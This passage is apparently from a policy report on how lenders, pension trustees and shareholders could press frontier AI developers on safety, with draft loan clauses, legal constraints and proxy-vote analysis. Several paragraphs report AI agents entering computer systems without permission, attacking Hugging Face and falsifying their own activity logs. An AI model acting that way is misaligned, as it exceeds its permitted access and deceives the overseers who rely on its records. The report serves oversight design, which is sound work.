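These loans also show that a condition can be empty. Turner reports in *Banks draw ire as sustainability-linked loan given with zero KPIs* that one group of banks provided a facility worth about £1.1 billion with no performance indicators, on the understanding that the borrower would add them within 12 months. If a lender to an AI company agreed to define "serious incident" after paying out the money, it would give up most of its power to insist on a strict definition.

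### Four draft clauses

The following clauses are invented examples for a loan made directly to a frontier developer. A data center loan would need different wording, because the borrower is often not the company that runs the models.

The first clause requires an outside evaluation before the first payout:

> Before the first payout, the developer will give the lenders a report from an evaluator they have approved. The evaluator will test the developer's most capable model, even if the developer uses it only internally, and try to defeat its safeguards. The lenders will pay once the evaluator confirms that the developer has fixed every weakness this contract defines as serious.

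Without the last sentence, the developer could meet the condition by delivering a report full of unsolved problems. The clause covers only the model that exists when the loan begins, so a lender making a five-year loan should ask for a new evaluation before later payouts.

Next is a duty to report serious incidents:

> The developer will tell the lenders within three days of learning that one of its models has entered a computer system without permission or escaped the limits of a test. It will do the same if someone steals a model or uses one to attempt mass harm. Every three months, it will search its records for incidents it has missed.

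The regular search matters because developers don't always recognize an incident when it happens. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorized internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth. If the contract had covered only incidents the company already knew about, its lenders might have heard nothing until then.

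The interest rate could depend on a yearly audit:

> Each year, an approved auditor will check whether the developer followed its safety policy as it read on the day of signing. If the auditor finds a serious breach, the interest rate will rise by 0.25 percentage points until the auditor confirms the developer has corrected it. A change to the policy counts only if the auditor finds the new version at least as strict.

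Under this wording, the developer cannot avoid a breach by weakening its policy, but it can still improve the policy as models change. The audit covers only whether the developer follows its own rules. If those rules were weak at signing, lenders would learn little about how safe the models are, even from a perfect audit.

Finally, the lenders could stop paying out money after an uncured breach:

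> If the developer breaks a safety promise, the lenders will give it 30 days to fix the problem. If it does not, they will make no further payouts until the evaluator confirms the fix. If waiting would be dangerous, they may suspend payouts immediately for up to 14 days.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest similar limits on the powers of their proposed supervisor, including a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend and a fast right of appeal. A loan from many banks would also need to specify how many of them must agree to a stop. The lenders could keep paying for security and safety work during the stop, so that the people fixing the breach still have funding.

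### How much pressure the clauses would apply

Suppose a hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $67 billion and a fully drawn $10 billion loan. If breaking a safety promise raised its interest rate by 0.25 percentage points, it would pay an extra $25 million a year, which is a little over three hours of revenue. If keeping the promise meant delaying an important model by a week, breaking it and paying the higher rate could easily be cheaper.

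The step would have to be 6.7 percentage points to cost 1% of revenue. Lenders sometimes agree on large steps for commercial reasons. For example, the interest on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom can rise by four percentage points if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. That would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion a year if it had issued all $42 billion of the notes. A small safety step might still have some effect if other lenders learned that an auditor had found a serious failure and demanded better terms.

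Stopping payouts can put much more pressure on a developer than the interest step. Suppose the developer has drawn $6 billion and expects the other $4 billion. The interest step would now cost only $15 million a year, while a stop would withhold the whole $4 billion. The effect of a stop depends on whether the developer can replace the money. If another lender provides it at an interest rate two percentage points higher, the stop costs the developer $80 million a year. If nobody does, the developer may be unable to pay for chips it has already ordered.

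The same stop would hardly affect a developer with $100 billion in cash. It is also useless once the developer has drawn the full loan, so lenders who want to keep this power have to pay out the loan over time.

### A condition that rewards hiding incidents

The simplest way to write a safety condition is to raise the interest rate whenever the developer has a serious incident. This gives staff a reason to classify incidents as minor, and managers a reason not to look for them. If an incident adds $25 million in interest and lenders discover 30% of hidden incidents, hiding one costs $7.5 million on average, compared with $25 million for reporting it.

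Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where a surgeon judged by death rates can improve them by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge whether people disclosed the evidence and answered warnings properly, even if the decision turned out badly. In a loan, the lenders could apply the penalty to concealment:

> The interest rate will rise if the developer reports an incident late, or if the evaluator finds one that the developer should have reported. Reporting an incident on time will not raise the rate.

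With the same numbers, reporting an incident no longer adds interest, while hiding one still costs $7.5 million on average. The evaluator needs direct access to a sample of the original logs, because the developer could otherwise choose what the evaluator sees. An AI agent also shouldn't write the only record of its own actions, since OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs during the 2026 incident.

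This wording doesn't remove every reason to hide an incident. A developer may still fear lawsuits, regulators or a falling share price more than it fears its lenders. If an incident shows that the developer had switched off a promised safeguard, the lenders should still be able to act on that breach, because otherwise a prompt report would excuse any breach.

### A condition that penalizes a pause

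Ordinary financial terms can discourage a developer from stopping dangerous work. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and missed its revenue conditions as a result, it could owe Broadcom the higher interest rate unless their contract makes an exception. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns of the same pressure across the industry, where heavy investment and debt can push companies to speed up automation to justify what they have already spent.

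A lender could therefore add a safety condition to a loan whose other terms push the developer in the opposite direction. Suppose the invented developer must earn at least $60 billion a year and expects $67 billion. If it delays a model for three months and earns only $58 billion, it breaches the loan by being careful. An exception could say:

> If the developer pauses work because its safety policy requires it, the lenders will not treat the pause as a breach or a reason to stop payouts. They will not enforce the revenue target for up to six months if the evaluator confirms the safety reason within 14 days. The developer will still pay interest and repay the loan on time.

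The evaluator's confirmation makes it harder for a developer with falling sales to present a commercial problem as a safety pause. The time limit and continuing payments protect the lenders, but they may still pressure a developer with little cash to resume work too early.

Lenders have considered comparable exceptions for companies that lose business to AI. Legal 500's *Acts Of God, Acts Of AI* (2026) describes a €470 million financing in which the private equity firm H.I.G. Capital reportedly secured terms that let the borrower adjust its earnings calculations for the effects of AI and delay the consequences of certain missed payments. Lenders rejected similar wording in a financing for Bain Capital. A developer that wants protection for safety pauses may therefore have to bargain for it, perhaps by accepting a higher interest rate from the start.

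## The view that financiers should not police AI safety

Safety clauses like these would let lenders cut off a developer's funding over how it tests or releases its models. Critics doubt that financiers are allowed to use other people's savings this way, have any right to decide such questions, or would decide them well. Most of these critics were writing about climate change and diversity policies, not AI, but their reasoning applies to any attempt to change companies through finance.

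### The duty to beneficiaries

Pension trustees and fund managers invest other people's money. If they accept lower returns to make AI safer, savers pay for a cause they may not share. Keith Sonderling, the US Labor Secretary, holds that trustees must invest "solely in the financial interests of workers and retirees", according to Townhall's *Your Retirement Savings Aren't a Political Slush Fund* (2026). The article, which supports him, is mainly about shareholder votes. Only about 5% of 401(k) plans (workplace retirement accounts) offered a fund with environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in 2025, but managers also vote the shares in ordinary funds, sometimes for things savers oppose.

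In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) sets these duties for most private-sector retirement plans, but not for public funds such as New York City's. On November 23, 2026, the Department of Labor proposed a stricter rule that would require trustees to act only to maximize members' financial benefits, including when they vote shares or talk to companies. National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules* explains that trustees could still consider anything they reasonably judge relevant to risk and return. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and the existing 2022 rule applies until the department adopts a new one. Opponents accuse the department of acting politically itself, including in As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026).

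Suppose a trustee is choosing between the bonds of two AI developers. Both bonds pay 6% and seem equally likely to be repaid, but one developer has much better safeguards against terrorists using its models. The 2022 rule lets the trustee break the tie in that developer's favor. The proposal would not, although even the department's 2020 rule kept a version of the tiebreaker, according to K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026). If the safer developer's bonds paid only 5.8%, the trustee could not accept the lower return for the public's sake under either the 2022 rule or the proposal, but could buy the bonds under both if the safeguards made default sufficiently less likely.

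British law gives trustees more discretion. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), an English court ruled against mineworkers' pension fund trustees who had refused to approve investments in industries that competed with coal, holding that members' best interests are normally their financial interests. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries* (2014) that trustees should consider any financially material factor, however it is labelled. They may also act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and there is no risk of significant financial harm to the fund. On a £10 million holding, accepting a 5.8% return instead of 6% would cost £20,000 a year, which a £1 billion fund could probably treat as insignificant.

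Under the duty argument, trustees can therefore still check a developer's safety practices, and may have to if an incident could cause a large loss, but there are limits on what they may give up to protect outsiders. An American trustee would also need evidence of the financial risk. OpenAI's delays and lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack would help, but the case would be harder to make because its investors have not clearly lost money.

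Trustees have some reason to be careful. In 2025, a federal judge found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting its business ties to the asset manager BlackRock influence how it ran its employees' retirement plan. He later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss.

### Who should decide about public danger

In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives who spend shareholders' money on social goals in effect impose taxes and decide how to spend them, which is the job of elected governments. A bank that could block a model's release would have similar power. It would weigh the danger of mass harm against benefits such as new medicines, on behalf of people who can't vote the bank out and may never see the contract.

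A small number of institutions could hold much of this power. The legal scholar John Coates warned in *The Problem of Twelve* (2018) that about a dozen people could gain practical control of most large American public companies, largely because of the growth of index funds. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has made a related complaint about proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), he said these firms have gained outsized influence over companies without owning shares in them.

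Governments can misuse financiers' power too. President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), accuses earlier regulators of pushing banks away from lawful businesses that the regulators disliked. Similarly, a government that couldn't pass an AI law might pressure banks to impose its restrictions instead.

But where no law settles the question, the developer's executives, who are also unelected, decide what to release. If one bank declines a loan, the developer can still borrow elsewhere. The legitimacy objection is much stronger when all the large lenders impose the same condition, because a developer that depends on debt then faces something close to a ban. Lenders could partly meet the objection by holding developers to existing laws and the developers' own published policies instead of inventing standards.

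Financiers in aviation and medicine already make decisions that depend on safety, but they mostly rely on a public regulator to decide what is safe enough. Aircraft leases usually require the airline to keep the plane certified as airworthy and follow an approved maintenance program, and investors in drug companies often pay in stages as a drug passes its trials. American regulators issue nothing like an airworthiness certificate for frontier models, so a lender would have to choose the safety standard as well as enforce it, and may lack the expertise to do so.

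Mining is a closer precedent. In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. Investors led by the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds then asked more than 700 companies for information about their dams. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, worked with the United Nations Environment Programme and the mining industry's main association on the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), and consulted the public on a draft. Investors had a large part in setting a safety standard, but shared the work with a public body and people outside finance. AI investors could do the same, although engineers understand how dams fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI might.

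### Competition claims

In the United States, financiers who agreed on common safety terms could face an antitrust suit. Texas and ten other states sued the index fund managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, and the coalition later grew to 13 states. The states allege that the managers used their shares in competing coal companies to make all of them cut production (Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*). Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, says a "BlackRock-led cartel" raised electricity prices (Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Paxton Secures Historic, Industry-Changing Agreement with Vanguard*).

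In August 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed. He relied on allegations that the managers had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met coal executives and voted the same way on disclosure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025). He was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. BlackRock called it an "absurd theory" that coal companies had conspired with their own shareholders, and State Street denied any collusion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock State Street Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

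Vanguard settled in February 2026 but denied breaking the law. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to sell or threaten to sell a company's shares to influence its conduct. It also gave up nominating directors and submitting shareholder proposals, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). The promise about selling shares isn't limited to coal or climate change, so Vanguard, one of the largest shareholders in Alphabet and Microsoft, can't threaten to sell if either releases a dangerous model. It can still vote and hold discussions solely for its investors' financial benefit. Vanguard agreed to leave the PRI, which had helped write the mining standard.

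BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. Jarvis reported in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (November 2, 2026) that the judge had narrowed the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska proceed with claims on behalf of residents who buy electricity.

A similar suit over AI would depend on what the financiers had agreed to do. If the large fund managers jointly pressed Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to delay new models, a state could argue that they were restricting output, as the states allege about coal. A joint demand for outside testing would be easier to defend, since a developer could meet it without selling less. Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan to wait until enough developers have signed carries a separate risk, because competitors would be agreeing on when an outsider could stop their work. A lender that sets its own terms has made no agreement with a rival,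 and banks that share a loan have an ordinary commercial reason to negotiate its terms together.

Competition authorities can allow agreements they think benefit the public. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority did this for some environmental agreements in its *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), but the guidance doesn't cover AI safety.

### Fair banking and proxy advice

An American bank that acts alone could still face a complaint that its lending is political. The August 2025 order directs regulators to act against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes giving a customer worse loan terms because of political objections to its lawful business. Under the order, banks should instead rely on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". A bank would be exposed if it refused to lend to any frontier developer because the bank's directors opposed AI, but it would have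 a good defense if it charged one developer more after examining that developer's incidents and estimating their effect on repayment.

The order also told federal regulators to remove reputation risk, the danger that a customer's bad reputation will harm the bank, from their guidance where it could lead to political debanking. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to stop their examiners from criticizing banks over reputation risk. A bank worried about a careless developer would therefore do better to cite the risk of lawsuits and lost revenue than the risk of bad publicity. The order doesn't give developers a right to sue, but regulators can fine banks that break existing law. Regulators have less power over non-bank lenders such as private credit funds.

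The Trump administration has also acted against proxy advisers. Its December 2025 executive order starts from the premise that "investor returns should be the only priority", according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Aiming to Curb Influence of Proxy Advisory*. In April 2026, the Department of Labor said that advisers whose recommendations reach ERISA plans may owe duties to the plans' members. In August, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had reassured the largest adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services, about antitrust law, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026).

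Several states now require extra disclosures from proxy advisers that recommend voting against management, particularly for ESG reasons. An adviser that backed an AI safety proposal over a company's objections might have to make these disclosures. Courts have temporarily blocked the laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma on constitutional grounds but have not yet made final decisions.

Federal policy has also made it easier for funds not to vote. In December 2026, the SEC (2026) told investment advisers that they and their clients can agree not to vote, to copy how other shareholders vote, or to pass the choice to the fund's investors. The last option partly addresses the legitimacy objection, although a fund's investors are only some of the people AI could harm. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed in September to abolish the main rule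 that lets shareholders put proposals on company ballots.

None of these measures prohibits investors from voting for AI safety, but together they make doing so riskier than siding with management or staying out. A financier may also gain politically by funding AI without asking difficult questions. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that Texas once blacklisted BlackRock over ESG, but the company has won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centers and the gas plants that power them.

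### Why lenders may oppose a pause

Even a lender with a clear right to set safety conditions may not want a developer to stop work, because a long pause could leave the developer with too little income to cover its payments.

Suppose a lender would lose $5 billion if a developer defaulted. Pausing a model for six months would raise the chance of default from 2% to 5%, which adds $150 million to the lender's expected loss. Releasing it immediately carries a 1% chance of an incident that would bankrupt the developer and do $500 billion of damage to other people. That risk adds $50 million to the lender's expected loss and $5 billion to everyone else's. The lender would therefore be better off if the developer released the model immediately.

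The result reverses if the developer has enough cash to get through the pause. If pausing raised the chance of default by only half a percentage point, it would cost the lender $25 million, and the lender should prefer to wait. But lenders have the most power over developers that are short of money, whose pauses most threaten repayment.

Lenders can still be more cautious than shareholders. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that shareholders in an indebted company may favor risky projects because they keep most of the gains, while lenders bear part of the losses. A lender might therefore oppose both a reckless new project and a pause in selling an existing model.

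Safety conditions might also strengthen the largest developers. A $5 million outside evaluation would take less than 0.01% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $67 billion, but 10% from a startup that earns $50 million. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some AI executives support regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. His firm invests in startups, so he had his own interest in the matter. He was writing about government rules, but expensive loan conditions could have the same effect.

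Lenders could limit this problem by requiring evaluations only for models with dangerous capabilities. Most startups build products on other companies' models, so they would not have to pay for an evaluation. A small company that trained a model able to help make a biological weapon would still need one, because the model would be just as dangerous as a large company's. If developers paid for evaluations through a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their supervisors, the largest could contribute more.

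## Do shareholders have the votes? AI proposals at large technology companies

Shareholders of the largest technology companies already vote on AI, mostly through shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that shareholders put to a company's annual meeting. In the United States these are usually advisory, so a board can legally ignore one that passes. The results at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which all build their own AI models, give some idea of how much support investors can gather against management. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable record, because OpenAI isn't listed and Anthropic listed only in November 2026.

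### How a proposal reaches the ballot

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder who has held at least $2,000 of a company's shares for three years put a proposal of up to 500 words in the company's proxy statement. The company sends this document to shareholders before the annual meeting, with a card or online form for voting. The form authorizes a representative, usually a company manager, to cast the shareholder's votes as instructed. Most large investors vote this way and never attend the meeting.

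Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a company can leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement on certain grounds. One ground is that the proposal concerns ordinary business, which managers are supposed to run without a shareholder vote. Alphabet could easily use this ground to challenge a demand that it delay a particular model. It would probably find it harder to exclude a request for a report on how the board oversees dangerous models.

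Companies used to ask the SEC's staff to agree in advance that they could exclude a shareholder proposal. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on almost all of these requests, citing limited resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the large amount of guidance already published (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). A company still had to give the SEC and the shareholder its reasons, but could then exclude the proposal without the staff's view, at the risk of a lawsuit. If the company stated that it had a reasonable basis, the staff would send a letter saying they had no objection, without judging whether the company was right. *The 2026 Proxy Season* counted about 191 exclusion notices and 158 such letters that season. In August 2026 the staff stopped sending these letters too, according to *SEC Completes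 Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues).

Companies in general don't seem to have excluded proposals at a much higher rate than before, but the change may have mattered more at Amazon. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them. That count doesn't show how many of the seven concerned AI or whether shareholders withdrew any.

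The PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* shows that some shareholders responded by campaigning against the directors they held responsible for the exclusions. Rubinstein, an Amazon director, still received 90% of the votes for and against him, based on the totals in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), and Norges Bank Investment Management voted for him. Directors at technology companies averaged 94.3% support in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), so the campaign may have reduced his support by a few points.

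If the SEC's plan to abolish the rule succeeds, shareholders will lose this route. The agency argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule goes beyond the powers Congress gave it. State law and each company's own rules would decide which proposals the company must include. If neither gave shareholders a right to have a proposal included, they would have to prepare and send out their own voting materials, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains. A large pension fund could afford that more easily than a small church fund, and small funds file many of the proposals.

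### What shareholders voted on

Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Shareholders voted on more of these proposals over the same period. The companies' filings show ten in 2026, with average support matching Glass Lewis's 7.6%.

The most popular proposal asked Amazon to report on how its data centers and AI would affect its existing climate targets. It received 18.4%, down from 20.1% for the same request a year earlier. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. This proposal received 12.3% at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta, compared with 12.4% and 9.9% in 2025. Support for these repeated requests was fairly steady, and much of the latest fall in the average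 came from new proposals that few shareholders supported, such as a request for Alphabet to report on the water its AI uses, which received 1.5%. The larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to interpret because the subjects of the proposals also changed, with more about the environment.

One of the ten results is very weak evidence of investors' opinions. Glass Lewis reports that 0.001% of votes at Amazon supported an advisory council on AI made up mainly of workers. Amazon's filing shows 49,093 votes for the council and about 7.89 billion against, or 0.0006% in favor, which rounds to the same figure. But the proposal was not among the four shareholder proposals listed in Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). A warehouse worker, Joan Morris, presented it from the floor of the meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth*.

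Investors who voted in advance therefore could not use the company's form to support the council proposal. Yet exactly as many votes were counted on it as on the other shareholder proposals, so Amazon's managers evidently cast the absent investors' votes against it. The result mostly reflects who held the proxies, though Glass Lewis treats it as a sign that investors are reluctant to overrule boards. Without this proposal, the 2026 average would be about 8.5%.

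This could become more common if the SEC's plan goes ahead. A company could then vote its proxies on a proposal it had left off the form, even if the shareholder who made the proposal had sent out separate voting materials. Investors could tick a box to stop the company from voting their shares.

Four of the ten proposals were about the environmental effects of AI and data centers. Two were about the data used to develop AI, and one each was about privacy in chatbots, misinformation, the board's oversight of AI, and Amazon's workers. None were about dangerous capabilities, loss of control, or safety testing.

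The closest proposal, put to Alphabet by the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada, would have made the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. Directors with that duty might ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests, but the proposal did not require them to. It received only 3.7% of votes. Glass Lewis suggests that some investors may have worried about overloading audit committees, which already have to check the company's accounts. An investor could therefore vote against this proposal and still want closer oversight of dangerous models.

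Results across the American market are similar. Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 AI proposals in the 2026 season, up from 12 in 2024, on subjects ranging from military uses to automation. Median support was about 10%, and none of the proposals voted on had passed. Investors who opposed proposals on water or training data might still support one on safety testing.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta held their 2026 meetings in May and June, and proposals were due months earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so shareholders' first chance to cite the attack will be in their proposals for the 2027 meetings.

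A proxy adviser's recommendation could make a large difference to a safety proposal. At the roughly 3,000 American companies Cooley studied, social proposals averaged 34% support when Institutional Shareholder Services recommended them and 10% when it opposed them. Some of that gap probably exists because the adviser recommends proposals investors would back anyway.

### How founders' votes change the result

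Dual-class shares give some holders, usually the founders, more votes per share than others. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten, and its Class C shares have none (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, 2026). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares. According to Glass Lewis, they held 52.9% of all votes at the time of the June 2026 meeting, although they and the other insiders with Class B shares own only a small part of the company.

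We can use this to estimate how other shareholders voted on the AI data proposal. The meeting represented 91.3% of all votes. If the founders cast their full 52.9%, they accounted for about 58% of the votes at the meeting, leaving 42% for other shareholders. The proposal received 12.3% of the vote. If both founders opposed it, all of that support came from other shareholders, so about 29% of their votes were in favor.

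This assumes that the founders voted all their shares against the proposal. Both parts of that assumption are fairly safe, because each founder has more than 3.5 billion votes, while the proposal received only 1.5 billion and only 1.2 billion were not represented at the meeting. Neither founder could have cast half his votes for the proposal, or kept half of them out of the meeting.

The 29% is slightly too low because the turnout figure includes 580 million votes that brokers held for clients who gave no instructions. Brokers can't cast those votes on shareholder proposals. Without those votes, the founders account for about 61% of the votes for and against the proposal, and support among everyone else rises to about 31%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates 37.6% because it excludes all Class B shares, including those held by other insiders, and assumes they all opposed the proposal.

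Mark Zuckerberg has about 3.42 billion votes at Meta, according to company filings cited in *Meta AGM Results*. If we subtract these from the votes against the AI data proposal in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), support for the proposal rises from 10.2% to about 33%. The same method gives the following results for the AI proposals at both companies.

| Company | Subject of the proposal | Official support | Estimated support without founders |
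|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabet | Data used to develop AI | 12.3% | 31% |
| Alphabet | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 24% |
| Alphabet | Climate goals and data centers | 7.4% | 19% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 10% |
| Alphabet | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 4% |
| Meta | Data used to develop AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta | Climate goals and data centers | 6.9% | 22% |
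| Meta | Privacy in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |

Amazon is a useful comparison because its shares all carry one vote each and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of them. Shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta voted on similar proposals about data centers and climate goals. Official support was 18.4% at Amazon and about 7% at Alphabet and Meta, but most of that difference came from the founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta. Without those votes, support was 19% at Alphabet and 22% at Meta.

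Microsoft also has one vote per share. At its December 2024 meeting, about 36% of votes supported a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center on where the company gets its AI data. That is close to the estimates of 31% and 33% for the group's proposals at Alphabet and Meta. The requests and dates differed, but the result makes it more plausible that roughly a third of votes not held by founders can favor an AI proposal.

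A third of the vote would not be enough to win, even at a company without controlling founders. The AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta would all have failed even if the founders had not voted. Dual-class shares matter more for a proposal that most outside investors want. If every shareholder except the founders had supported the data proposal at Alphabet, it would still have received only about 39% of the vote.

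Founders have already used their extra votes to block proposals to abolish those votes. In 2026, the proposals received 31.2% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. Excluding the founders' votes, support was an estimated 79% and 85%, respectively. Meta's shareholders also voted on whether the company should publish vote results by share class, which would make such estimates unnecessary. That proposal failed with 20.1% of the vote, though support was about 65% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

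An investor who wants Alphabet or Meta to test its models more carefully can't rely on winning a vote. The founders would have to agree, or decide that ignoring the other shareholders had become too damaging. Anthropic's founders have similar control.

### What a losing proposal can do

Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one for three years if the last vote was below 5% after one attempt, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. The founders' votes count toward these percentages. The AI data proposal has been voted on twice at both Alphabet and Meta and remains below 15% at each. If the current rule still applies in 2027, both companies could exclude it, even though about a third of the outside votes supported it.

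At Alphabet, a proposal needs about 38% of the outside votes to reach 15% overall, and about 64% to reach 25%. Over several years, a safety proposal could therefore drop off the ballot even if a clear majority of outside investors supported it. A new proposal on safety testing would start at the 5% threshold, which requires only about 13% of the outside votes, unless Alphabet could persuade a court that the proposal repeated an earlier one.

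Shareholders can also get results without a vote. A company may prefer to negotiate rather than oppose a proposal in public, and the shareholder can offer to withdraw it in return for a commitment. Mondaq reports that one of the SEC's reasons for abolishing the rule is that a right to appear in the company's voting materials strengthens shareholders' position in these negotiations.

Microsoft made such a deal in 2021 with As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group that had filed a proposal asking the company to study the benefits of making its devices easier to repair. The group withdrew the proposal after Microsoft agreed to commission an independent study and to make parts and repair instructions more widely available by the end of 2022. The commitment went further than a promise to consider the subject, and the group could check whether Microsoft kept it.

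A failed vote can have a similar effect if it is close enough to worry the board. In February 2020, about 40% of votes at Apple supported a proposal on freedom of expression, which shareholders had filed after the company removed apps in China. Apple had opposed the proposal, but later that year it published a human rights policy that included a commitment to freedom of expression. The vote was probably not the only reason, since human rights groups had also been criticizing Apple. The policy left Apple free to follow local law, and in 2024 the company removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store on the government's orders.

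Both requests cost the company little compared with its profits. A developer might similarly agree to publish more about its safety tests or hire an external evaluator, but it would have much more reason to resist a proposal that could delay an important model. The AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta have so far received much less official support than the one at Apple.

Alphabet has made one change that resembles what its shareholders asked for on AI. It created a Risk and Compliance Committee on its board in October 2025, and later cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on audit-committee oversight. A lawsuit explains the committee better than the proposal does, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts the proposal as the only one that can be said to have influenced the company. Shareholders had sued Alphabet's directors for exposing the company to antitrust liability,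 and in a settlement announced in mid-2025, Alphabet agreed to create a board committee on risk and compliance and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. The founders' votes could not block that claim, although the shareholders needed evidence of past misconduct to bring it.

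## Do asset owners vote as their own expectations say?

Asset owners are institutions that invest on behalf of other people, such as pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. They can't outvote the founders of Alphabet or Meta, but their votes show whether they act on what they say they expect of companies. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is a useful case because it has set out what it expects of companies on AI and its votes are public. It publishes them five days before each meeting and explains any vote against a board's recommendation, according to NBIM's *Voting is one of our most important means of influence*.

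### NRK's review of the votes

In 2026, Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reviewed the fund's votes since 2013 on nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies. NRK concluded that the fund had repeatedly voted against proposals that seemed to match its own expectations, especially when the company's board opposed them. *Å ikke velge er også et valg*, a commentary published on the Norwegian technology news site Digi.no, says that some of these proposals asked companies to look into the ethics and risks of AI, the effects of social media on children, or their own lobbying.

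The fund voted more than 400 times against proposals on climate, privacy and children's safety online, according to Moja Norwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026), an article on a Polish-language news site in Norway. For example, it opposed requests for Apple and Google to be more open about child safety. Overall, it supported 89.8% of board proposals and opposed 54.6% of shareholder proposals.

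Those two percentages are little help in judging whether the fund votes in line with its expectations. Most of what boards propose is routine, such as electing a director or appointing an auditor. Shareholders also propose things that the fund's expectations give it no reason to support, such as a 2026 request that Alphabet set up a committee on its lack of viewpoint diversity. The 400 votes are more relevant, but to interpret them we would need to know how many similar proposals the fund supported, and how many of the 400 were on proposals for something the company was already doing.

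The result also depends on what counts as a proposal that matches the fund's expectations. If the fund expects companies to protect children but votes against a proposal asking a company to report on how it does so, someone who compares only the subjects would call the vote inconsistent. The fund applies a narrower test that considers whether the issue is material (important enough to the company), how prescriptive the proposal is, and how much it covers, according to TRT World's *Norway's $1.8T wealth fund falls short on climate ambitions*. Eivind Fliflet, who led the fund's work with companies on environmental issues, said the fund often rejects proposals on these grounds even when their wording agrees with its expectations.

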